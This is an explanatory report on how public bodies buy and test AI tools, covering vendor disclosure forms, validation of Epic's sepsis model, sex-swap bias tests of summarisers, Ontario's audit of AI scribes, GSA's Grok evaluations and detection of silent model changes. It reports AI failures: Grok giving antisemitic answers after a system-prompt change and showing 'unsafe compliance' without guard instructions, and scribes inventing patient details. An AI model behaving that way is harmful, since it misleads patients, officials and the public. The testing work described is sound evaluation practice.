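The coalition warns vendors on its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* that it will keep their answers in a registry and may publish them. Publicity attracts vendors, especially small ones that want exposure, and some treat the form as an advertisement. It also makes them cautious. One vendor, who feared that competitors would see the answers, told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and has state counterparts. Another would not write down the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without much legal support had the greatest legal worries.

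Some vendors could not have answered fully, because a company that builds its product on another developer's model, such as GPT-4, often does not know what data the developer used.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can then ask who reviews what. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on the sheets alone, and they expect buyers to also need independent audits, pilots and tests. One public employee described a vendor that did its best with the form because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out.

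The evidence that the sheets fail as assessments is stronger than the evidence that they start useful conversations. The researchers counted the missing numbers, but they relied on interviewees' accounts of the conversations and did not follow purchases to see whether vendors later said more.

Vendors also need a reason to keep disclosing information, and that reason is strongest while they are competing for the contract. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) propose requiring a completed sheet for every contract award and renewal. San José already requires one for high-risk systems, and its cybersecurity and privacy teams review the answers. Such a rule would get vendors to complete the sheet, but those worried about competitors may still give vague answers unless the buyer can keep the details private.

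### What trade secrecy covers

A vendor can cite trade secrets to withhold information from a buyer, as the maker of the South Wales facial recognition software did with details of its training data. A public body can also cite them to avoid releasing information it already has. According to Kim and Kesari, an Idaho state agency would not disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits, claiming that it was a vendor's trade secret.

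Public bodies often have no information to release about the tools they use. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman reported on open-records requests to 42 US agencies about their predictive algorithms. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as what training data and inputs the tools used. Brauneis and Goodman considered overbroad trade-secret claims a problem, but not the biggest one. They wanted agencies to create proper records and obtain enough information from their contractors, and they thought agencies could usually explain a tool without publishing its code.

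Comparing the two studies does not measure progress, because the 2018 requests show what agencies held and the FactSheets show what vendors volunteer. A buyer with a typical FactSheet has at least a description of the tool's purpose, but information about training data is commonly missing.

US federal law has since become more favourable to vendors. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and for over forty years courts usually asked whether releasing it would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case about grocers' food-stamp sales. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, and the owner no longer has to show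 that release would cause harm.

According to the Department of Justice, information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that the information would be published. A federal buyer could therefore divide a vendor's answers into a public sheet, with the purpose, target and main test results, and a private annex on methods. State and city buyers have their own records laws and would need to check what they can promise vendors.

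Even good experts miss errors that outsiders might catch, so Zick and colleagues want assessments published rather than kept private. Little of the information that reveals that a tool has the wrong target needs to be secret. For example, a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a score predicts next year's medical costs.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act is making disclosure compulsory for uses it considers high-risk. That category includes many public-sector tools, such as those that help decide who gets benefits, assess pupils or evaluate evidence for the police. It also includes AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

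The maker of a high-risk tool must write technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including the intended purpose, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin and labelling of the training data, and the test results. The maker must also state the tool's target, meaning what it is "designed to optimise for".

Buyers will not automatically receive all of this. The maker has to keep the technical documentation available for regulators, while the buyer gets instructions for use. These must cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could create risks. They must cover the tool's performance for particular groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate". A buyer that wants to see the target in writing should ask for that part of the technical documentation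 in its tender. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk tool and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information the maker needs, which could help vendors who know little about the model inside their product.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A British council is outside the Act, but it could ask a vendor that also sells in the EU for the same documents.

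It is not yet known whether vendors will give better answers when documents are compulsory, and Kuehnert and colleagues recommend research on this. Companies worried about liability may write compulsory documents as blandly as voluntary ones.

### Following up a vague answer

One vendor in the FactSheet study claimed that its office chatbot showed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". The answer got the lowest score, and Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, uses it in TechBetter's *New research* as an example of an answer from which a buyer learns little. If the vendor of the tenancy tool writes the same sentence, the council can question each part of it.

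If a vendor claims high accuracy, the council should ask which field in the records counted as the right answer. If the vendor names arrears above £2,000 within six months, the tool predicts debt. If the vendor says "tenancy failure", the council needs the definition, because the term might include people who moved away for a new job.

A council can ask the vendor whose records it used for its internal tests and whether they showed who lost their home. A vendor that had only payment records cannot have tested its tool against evictions. If it had eviction records, the council can ask how many of the evicted households the tool flagged, and at what threshold. It should then ask for the same figure for evicted households that owed less than £500. A tool that flags most of the evicted households with large debts but hardly any of those with small debts is probably predicting debt, even if the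 vendor describes it as a homelessness tool.

*Which customers gave the feedback?* Managers who collect rent would be pleased with a tool that finds large debts, but officers who try to prevent evictions might not be. The council should ask to speak to some of those officers.

Finally, the council can ask the vendor for five anonymised cases in which the tool gave a low score and the household lost its home, with an explanation of each. A vendor that has tested its tool against evictions should have such cases. If it has none, the council can look for them by running the tool on its own closed cases.

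## Testing a prediction tool on the buyer's own records

In local validation, a buyer runs a tool on its own closed cases and compares the results with outcomes it has checked. This requires no access to the vendor's code or training data. The best-documented example involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a scoring tool that the American company Epic Systems builds into the records software it sells to hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if treated early. Every 15 minutes, the tool gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, doctors and nurses who open the patient's record see an alert.

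Epic released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. Across all possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the AUROC is the share in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two patients with sepsis score 40 and 10, and three without it score 20, 8 and 5, the tool ranks five of the six pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.83.

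In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, a public university with its own hospitals, published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 of their own hospital stays. The tool's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of patients but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic had developed the tool on a large dataset of 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

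### Choosing the outcome

Epic and Michigan got different figures largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the tool therefore predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He did not dispute Epic's calculations but objected to the proxy, which was of little use to hospitals that wanted to find the cases their staff were missing.

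The buyer's own professionals should write down what counts as a real case before anyone looks at the tool's scores. If they use the vendor's definition, they will mostly learn whether the tool does what the vendor trained it to do.

The choice of sepsis definition can change the results greatly. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the tool's second version at Mass General Brigham, a private hospital group in Massachusetts. They checked the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, against three official definitions. Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, requires signs of a suspected infection and of organ damage. The other two come from Medicare's quality measure for hospitals and from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks sepsis nationally.

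| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
| CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

The tool ranked patients best under Medicare's definition, but its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, which identifies more than twice as many cases. A vendor could truthfully quote whichever result looked best. Dutta and colleagues also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries identified sepsis correctly. A much smaller buyer could do the same check.

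### Fixing the time window and the denominator

Harris Health, the public hospital system of the county around Houston, switched on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 adult visits to its two emergency departments in 2023. Patients had sepsis in 5,433 of these visits, and the tool raised an alert in 7,183. Its measured performance depends on which alerts count as successes and which patients count as sepsis cases.

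| What counts as a success | Caught | Out of | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis began within six hours after the alert, leaving out cases flagged at other times | 550 | 3,730 | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Sepsis began within six hours after the alert, counting every case | 550 | 5,433 | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| The alert came before sepsis began | 1,126 | 5,433 | 20.7% | 15.7% |
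| The alert came at any time during the stay | 2,253 | 5,433 | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The paper's headline sensitivity is 14.7%. In 1,703 visits, the patient had sepsis and the tool raised an alert, but sepsis did not begin within the six hours after the alert. The headline calculation counts these visits as false alarms rather than sepsis cases, which reduces the denominator from 5,433 to 3,730. Including them as sepsis cases lowers sensitivity to 10.1%.

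The 41.5% figure, by contrast, favors the tool because it counts alerts that arrived after sepsis had begun. About half of the 2,253 alerts arrived after onset, and the median lead time was zero minutes. The third row is closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning, but its count is the least certain. The paper places all 1,126 of those alerts within six hours of onset, which is inconsistent with the 550 in the first two rows.

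A buyer can avoid this confusion by settling two rules before it sees any results. The first rule is how early an alert must come to be useful, which depends on what staff would do with it. An hour may be enough to start antibiotics, but a housing officer who hears about an eviction two days ahead can do very little. The second is that every real case stays in the denominator, including those the tool flagged too late.

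Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that went off at random. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom a tool leaves unflagged, was nearly the same as the tool's (95.5% against 95.3%). High specificity is weak evidence that a tool works, because any alert that goes off in about one visit in twenty will have it. Sensitivity within six hours was 14.7% for the tool and 1.3% for the random alert. The tool's scores contained information about sepsis, but much of it came too late to help.

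### Scores that repeat what staff already suspect

The alerts were probably late because version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the tool was partly detecting their suspicion.

Another Michigan study measured how much this mattered, using the tool's scores for 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they kept only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the test for infection in the blood.

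A buyer can run the same check on almost any scoring tool. The buyer lists the inputs that its own staff create, such as orders, referrals and case notes, and finds when each record first shows that somebody was worried. It then discards every later score and recalculates the tool's accuracy. If the council's tenancy tool used referrals to the homelessness team as an input, it might look excellent on last year's records and still give officers almost no new information.

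### Running the tool silently

Testing on old records is a good first step, but it can make a tool look better than it is. Staff add and correct entries after the event, so a closed file may contain information that nobody had when a warning would have been useful. Live alerts cause a different problem because they change what staff do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, which a sepsis alert prompts them to do. The alert can therefore help create the case it appears to have predicted. The Houston alerts were live throughout 2023, and Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

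Silent running avoids both problems. The tool scores live cases, but staff do not see the scores, and the buyer later compares them with the actual outcomes. Mass General Brigham did this for five and a half months in 2024, before it had decided whether to use the tool. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged 21% of all encounters, and about eight in nine of those patients did not have sepsis.

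Tufts Medicine, another private group in Massachusetts, ran version 2 silently for eleven weeks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results calculated in two ways. The usual method gives each hospital stay one score, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. This produced an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The second method checked each stay hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

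Testing a tool on each patient's highest score during a stay shows whether it ever flagged the right patients. Testing it on every score is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a nurse who sees an alert cannot know whether that score will be the highest of the stay. A buyer whose tool rescores the same people repeatedly needs both tests. If the tool scores each household once a month and the buyer acts on the list once a month, the first test is enough.

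How long a silent run needs to last depends on how many real cases occur. Tufts recorded 1,049 in its eleven weeks. The council in the earlier example sees 50 households in 1,000 lose their homes, and with 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could reflect a true figure from about 46% to 74%. Such a buyer would do better to test on several years of closed records first, then use a shorter silent run to check that the live tool behaves the same way. Another drawback of a silent run is that nobody acts on the correct warnings.

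### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic told Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also made the tool rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

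*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated tool on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and MetroHealth, Cleveland's public hospital system, are public bodies, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta is private. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

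| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

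Version 1 ran silently alongside version 2 and did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 0.07 to 0.14. Epic's own AUROCs for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent results this time. The researchers also tested whether version 2 was ahead of the staff by measuring it against the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). It still did reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

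In their discussion, Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before treatment began. Their results support this for cultures and antibiotics, but when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. The two teams cut off the scores in different ways, which may account for some of the gap.

The last row of the table matters to buyers because the study left out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count available. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

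A hospital also cannot simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had adopted MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and MetroHealth would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern with version 1 in a network of nine hospitals, where the tool did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

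*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. For version 1 of the sepsis tool, the pooled AUROC was 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported. Epic's figures were also higher than the pooled results for its tools that predict readmission (0.73 against 0.70), death within a year (0.89 against 0.76) and missed appointments (0.77 against about 0.62). For the tool that detects worsening patients, the pooled result was 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

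The pooled sepsis figure comes from only eleven sites, nine of them in that one network, and the results varied so much between sites that the average predicts little about any particular hospital. Patel and colleagues conclude that hospitals should at least run such tools silently before using them. They also suspect that hospitals publish disappointing results less often, in which case the real averages would be lower.

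### Finding out whom the errors affect

After calculating overall figures, a buyer can repeat the calculations for each group of people it serves. AUROC alone is a poor guide to differences between groups. At Tufts, it was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for everyone. But at the threshold of 25 that Epic had recommended for a first evaluation, the tool caught 35% of sepsis cases among the under-34s and 67% among patients over 69. Young patients with sepsis usually scored higher than other young patients, but most of those with sepsis still did not reach the threshold.

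The tool gave more false alarms for older patients, flagging 32% of the over-69s who did not have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of the under-34s. Results by race were closer. The tool detected 63% of sepsis cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients.

Small groups make such comparisons uncertain. Only 54 of the under-34s had sepsis, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. Even the top of that range is well below the figure for older patients, so the gap is probably real, but ten cases would have been too few to tell.

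Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. But they compared typical scores and AUROCs, and the Tufts figures show that similar AUROCs can mask substantial differences in performance. In Houston, where 59% of patients were Hispanic and 26% Black, Ostermayer and colleagues suggested that racial differences probably affected the tool's accuracy. They reported how common sepsis was in each group but not how well the alerts worked for each, so their data do not test this.

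### Comparing the tool with staff who don't have it

Even a timely and accurate alert adds nothing if staff would have acted anyway. The easiest way to check is to count the cases that the tool flagged and staff were slow to treat. The 2021 Michigan study found that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool flagged 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. Prompt action on the alerts could have helped at most those 183 patients, and staff would have had to deal with alerts on nearly 7,000 patients to do so.

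A stronger method is to show staff the alerts for some patients and hide them for others. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes a trial of version 1 that MetroHealth ran between August and December 2019. The hospital randomly assigned emergency patients to two groups, showing staff the alerts for 285 patients and silencing them for the other 313. The first group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the second. Over the next four weeks, the first group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the second. Epic (2021) publicised the trial that September as evidence of better outcomes for patients.

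The trial is evidence in the tool's favour, though it covered only one emergency department and a few hundred patients. It found no significant difference in length of stay or deaths in hospital, according to Hospital Healthcare. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued that validation studies measure how well the model performs, but the important question is whether physicians do better with it.

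He has a point, and a buyer that can randomise should consider doing so. The council could show its list to housing officers in half of its districts for six months and compare evictions. But the Cleveland trial does not invalidate the Michigan findings, because the tool seems to have worked better in some places than others. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study, co-written by Tarabichi, in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.77 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, one that treats many poor and uninsured patients. Michigan's figure was 0.63. In the Cleveland trial, pharmacists as well as doctors received the alerts, so some of the improvement may have come from how the hospital organised its response.

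### Testing again after a change

A validation result applies only to the version, settings and population tested. When Harris Health switched on version 1 in December 2022, the Michigan study was 18 months old and Epic had already released version 2. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Wong and colleagues, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Version 1 did worse than version 2 at all four sites in the 2026 test.

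A vendor update is the obvious reason to test again. If the old version can keep running in the background, as it did at those four sites, the buyer can compare both versions on the same patients. The buyer can do better by running the new version silently first, while staff keep using the old one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

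The buyer's own settings can also affect how well a tool performs. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff do not start to ignore them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the Tufts data, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced the tool while some patients were developing sepsis. Buyers should therefore test a tool with the settings they intend to use.

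A tool's results can change even when the tool and its threshold stay the same. Patel and colleagues point out that the two Michigan studies of version 1 used the same threshold and found almost the same AUROC, yet 12% of flagged patients had sepsis in one and 8% in the other. The studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently, and sepsis was less common in the second. Dutta and colleagues recalculated performance every week of their silent run to check for such changes, and found none in five and a half months. This monitoring is harder to interpret after a tool goes live, because staff respond to the alerts. Wong and colleagues partly dealt with that by checking that sepsis rates had stayed at their historical level.

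### When the outcome label is wrong

Local validation treats the buyer's record of what happened as the truth. If that record is wrong, the figures calculated from it will be wrong too, and more data of the same kind will not help. For example, the Sepsis-3 label counts only patients whose doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. When staff and the tool both miss a patient with sepsis, the test counts the missing alert as correct.

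Suppose that 100 patients have sepsis and staff recognise 80 of them. If the tool flags 48 of those 80, the hospital will report a sensitivity of 60%. If the tool also flags 4 of the 20 whom staff missed, its true sensitivity is 52%, and the hospital will count those 4 alerts, the most valuable ones, as false alarms.

Splitting the results by group does not correct for diagnoses missing from the records. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group of patients, those cases do not appear in that group's figures, and the tool may look equally good for every group. Training the tool on local data can make the problem worse, because the tool then learns from the same incomplete diagnoses the buyer later uses to test it. Similarly, the care-management score that predicted cost would probably have passed a test against a hospital's own cost records.

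To catch errors of this kind, someone has to review cases independently of the label. Wong and colleagues describe physician review of records as the standard for judging automated definitions. A hospital could give doctors a random sample of records with the scores hidden, including patients who never received antibiotics, especially those who died or came back within days. To find tenants missing from its eviction records, the council could trace a sample of ended tenancies, including those of households with low scores, and find out where the people went.

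## Testing a language-model tool and noticing when it changes

Suppose the council also buys a tool that summarises housing files, so that an officer can read one page before a visit instead of forty. Unlike a score, a summary has no outcome to check it against, and two experienced officers could write different but equally good ones. The tool may also write a different summary of the same file each time, because a language model usually generates text partly at random.

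The council also cannot assume that the tool has stayed the same since it was tested. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request. The developer can change the model, and so can a company that hosts it for the vendor. Sometimes nobody announces a change because nobody knows about it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

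### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, the tester gives the tool two versions of the same case that differ in one detail, such as the person's sex, and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to define a perfect summary, because the two outputs should be equivalent. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used this method on adult social care records from a London local authority.

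The records contained social workers' descriptions of older people's needs. Rickman had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite each description with the person's sex swapped, so that Mrs Smith with poor mobility became Mr Smith. Rickman dropped texts in which a swap would change the facts, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions of every text at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Two models from 2019 served as a baseline. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024.

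Both versions of each text used health terms equally often, so any difference in the summaries came from the model that wrote them. Rickman counted the terms:

| Terms about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

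All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched all 29,616 summaries for diagnoses that were not in the original texts and found 18, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's.

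The gap in physical health terms is under 5%. An officer reading summaries at work would not notice it, because each real case has only one version. The gap could still matter, since councils allocate care according to need, but Rickman did not test whether care managers would decide differently after reading the two versions.

The contrast between the models also calls for some caution. Llama 3 had corrected and rewritten the texts before it summarised them, which may have helped it. Rickman also left out texts of more than 500 words, though a real care file can span decades. Other researchers have found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Both models are now old. Still, two models of the same generation, given the same files, behaved differently enough for one to fail, so when a vendor replaces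 its model, the buyer's earlier test result is out of date.

A council could copy the method with a few hundred closed housing files, changing a tenant's sex or swapping an English surname for a Somali one. The measuring tools are worth checking too. Rickman first ran the paired originals through three programs that rate how positive a text is, and discarded one because it rated the men's and women's versions differently. The other two barely agreed with each other, and plain word counts explained more than either. Each comparison is also worth repeating, because a single pair of outputs may differ by chance. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 heart patients' notes, with the sex swapped in each. The researchers sent 10,000 prompts, an average of 100 for each version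 of each note.

Paired tests miss any fault that affects both versions equally. If the summariser leaves out every mention of a disabled child, it will do so for Mr Smith and Mrs Smith alike.

### Questions that the buyer writes and marks

Someone who knows the work has to check the outputs against a standard to catch such faults. The council's officers could choose 60 closed files and list for each one the facts that any summary must include and the errors that would fail it outright, such as an invented debt or a wrong hearing date. Two officers would then mark each summary separately, without knowing which product it came from. The council would keep the files and the marking standard to itself and reuse them after every change.

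Ontario, Canada, ran a test of this kind before approving AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Clinical and technical staff from the health ministry and a provincial agency assessed the notes, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes from most of the vendors the province later approved.

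AI notetakers from 20 approved vendors were tested on two simulated consultations. Nine vendors' tools invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The last count is uncertain because the C.D. Howe Institute puts the share with omissions at only 30%.

Two consultations are too few to show that a tool is reliable. A tool that makes a serious error in one in twenty notes has a 90% chance of writing two without one. A test of 60 consultations would reveal at least one such error about 95% of the time. Nine vendors' tools invented something even in so short a test, which suggests that such errors were common.

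The test found the errors, but they hardly affected the result. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still reached the pass mark. Vendors also processed the recordings without evaluators watching, so they could have corrected the notes before sending them in.

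The province's minister for procurement said the errors had occurred in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test put no patients at risk, but its purpose was to help choose the vendors. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the purchase, accepted four of the auditor's five recommendations to it and part of the fifth. The purchase went ahead anyway, and Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* still listed at least 26 approved suppliers after the audit.

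Marking 60 summaries takes days of officers' time, so small councils would save effort by sharing results with each other. The White House budget office similarly wants US agencies to share what they learn about AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, through a website built by the General Services Administration (GSA). But the agencies that GAO examined were not yet collecting such lessons systematically.

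### GSA's tests of Grok

GSA also tests models for other federal agencies. In the summer of 2025, its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. GSA's testers run a model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one, then with a hostile one, and a safety board reviews the results for the whole family of models. The system prompt matters because it can change a model's answers. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had just produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers after somebody apparently added an instruction that it should "not shy away" from certain claims.

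GSA's safety team decided that Grok 4 met its guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In September 2025, GSA offered Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 each (GSA, 2025). A GSA team later found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to a report quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The two findings may be compatible, since a model can behave well with protective instructions and badly without them. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the testers used the same configuration its staff will get.

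The later report did not change the purchase. GSA said it had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its purchasing schedule. But it kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal staff try out models, largely because of safety concerns. An earlier test by the National Security Agency had more influence. The NSA reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security problems specific to Grok, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it. The Pentagon still signed a contract with xAI in July 2025 and planned to put Grok on its own AI platform.

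Few agencies seem to have taken up GSA's offer. The American Bazaar (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok appeared in three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025. The tests may have contributed to the low uptake, but Grok also arrived late in the year, when agencies were already using its rivals.

A model can pass GSA's evaluations of general behaviour and still summarise housing files badly. In March 2026, GSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology agreed to develop hands-on testing within real federal workflows, which would be closer to a question set written by the people who do the work.

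### Noticing a silent change

Question sets are too expensive to run every week, so buyers need a cheaper way to detect changes. One different answer doesn't show that the tool has changed when its answers vary anyway, but buyers can compare the pattern of many answers. Suppose the council asks the tool to name a colour 50 times in January and 50 times in June. It answers blue 40 times and green 10 times in January, then blue 20 times and green 30 times in June.

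To find out whether chance could explain the shift, the council mixes all 100 answers together, deals them at random into two piles of 50 and measures how much the piles differ. It repeats this thousands of times. If only a small share of the deals, usually under 5%, produce a difference as large as the real one, the council concludes that something changed. In this example, fewer than one deal in a thousand would do so. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

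Whole sentences need a subtler measure of difference than a count of colours. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this one:

difference = similarity within January + similarity within June − 2 × similarity between January and June

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same question. The researchers' preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or word fragment. Here the answers are colours, so two answers either match or do not. At the rates above, two January answers match 68% of the time, two June answers 52%, and a January answer and a June answer 44%. The difference is 68 + 52 − (2 × 44), or 32 points, and it would be close to zero if nothing had changed.

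In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model to other software, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published, and some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Newer methods cost so little that a buyer could run them every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its reply. They tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They wrote to some of the providers. Two did not respond and two declined to give details, so no provider confirmed a change. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they surveyed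 reveal these probabilities.

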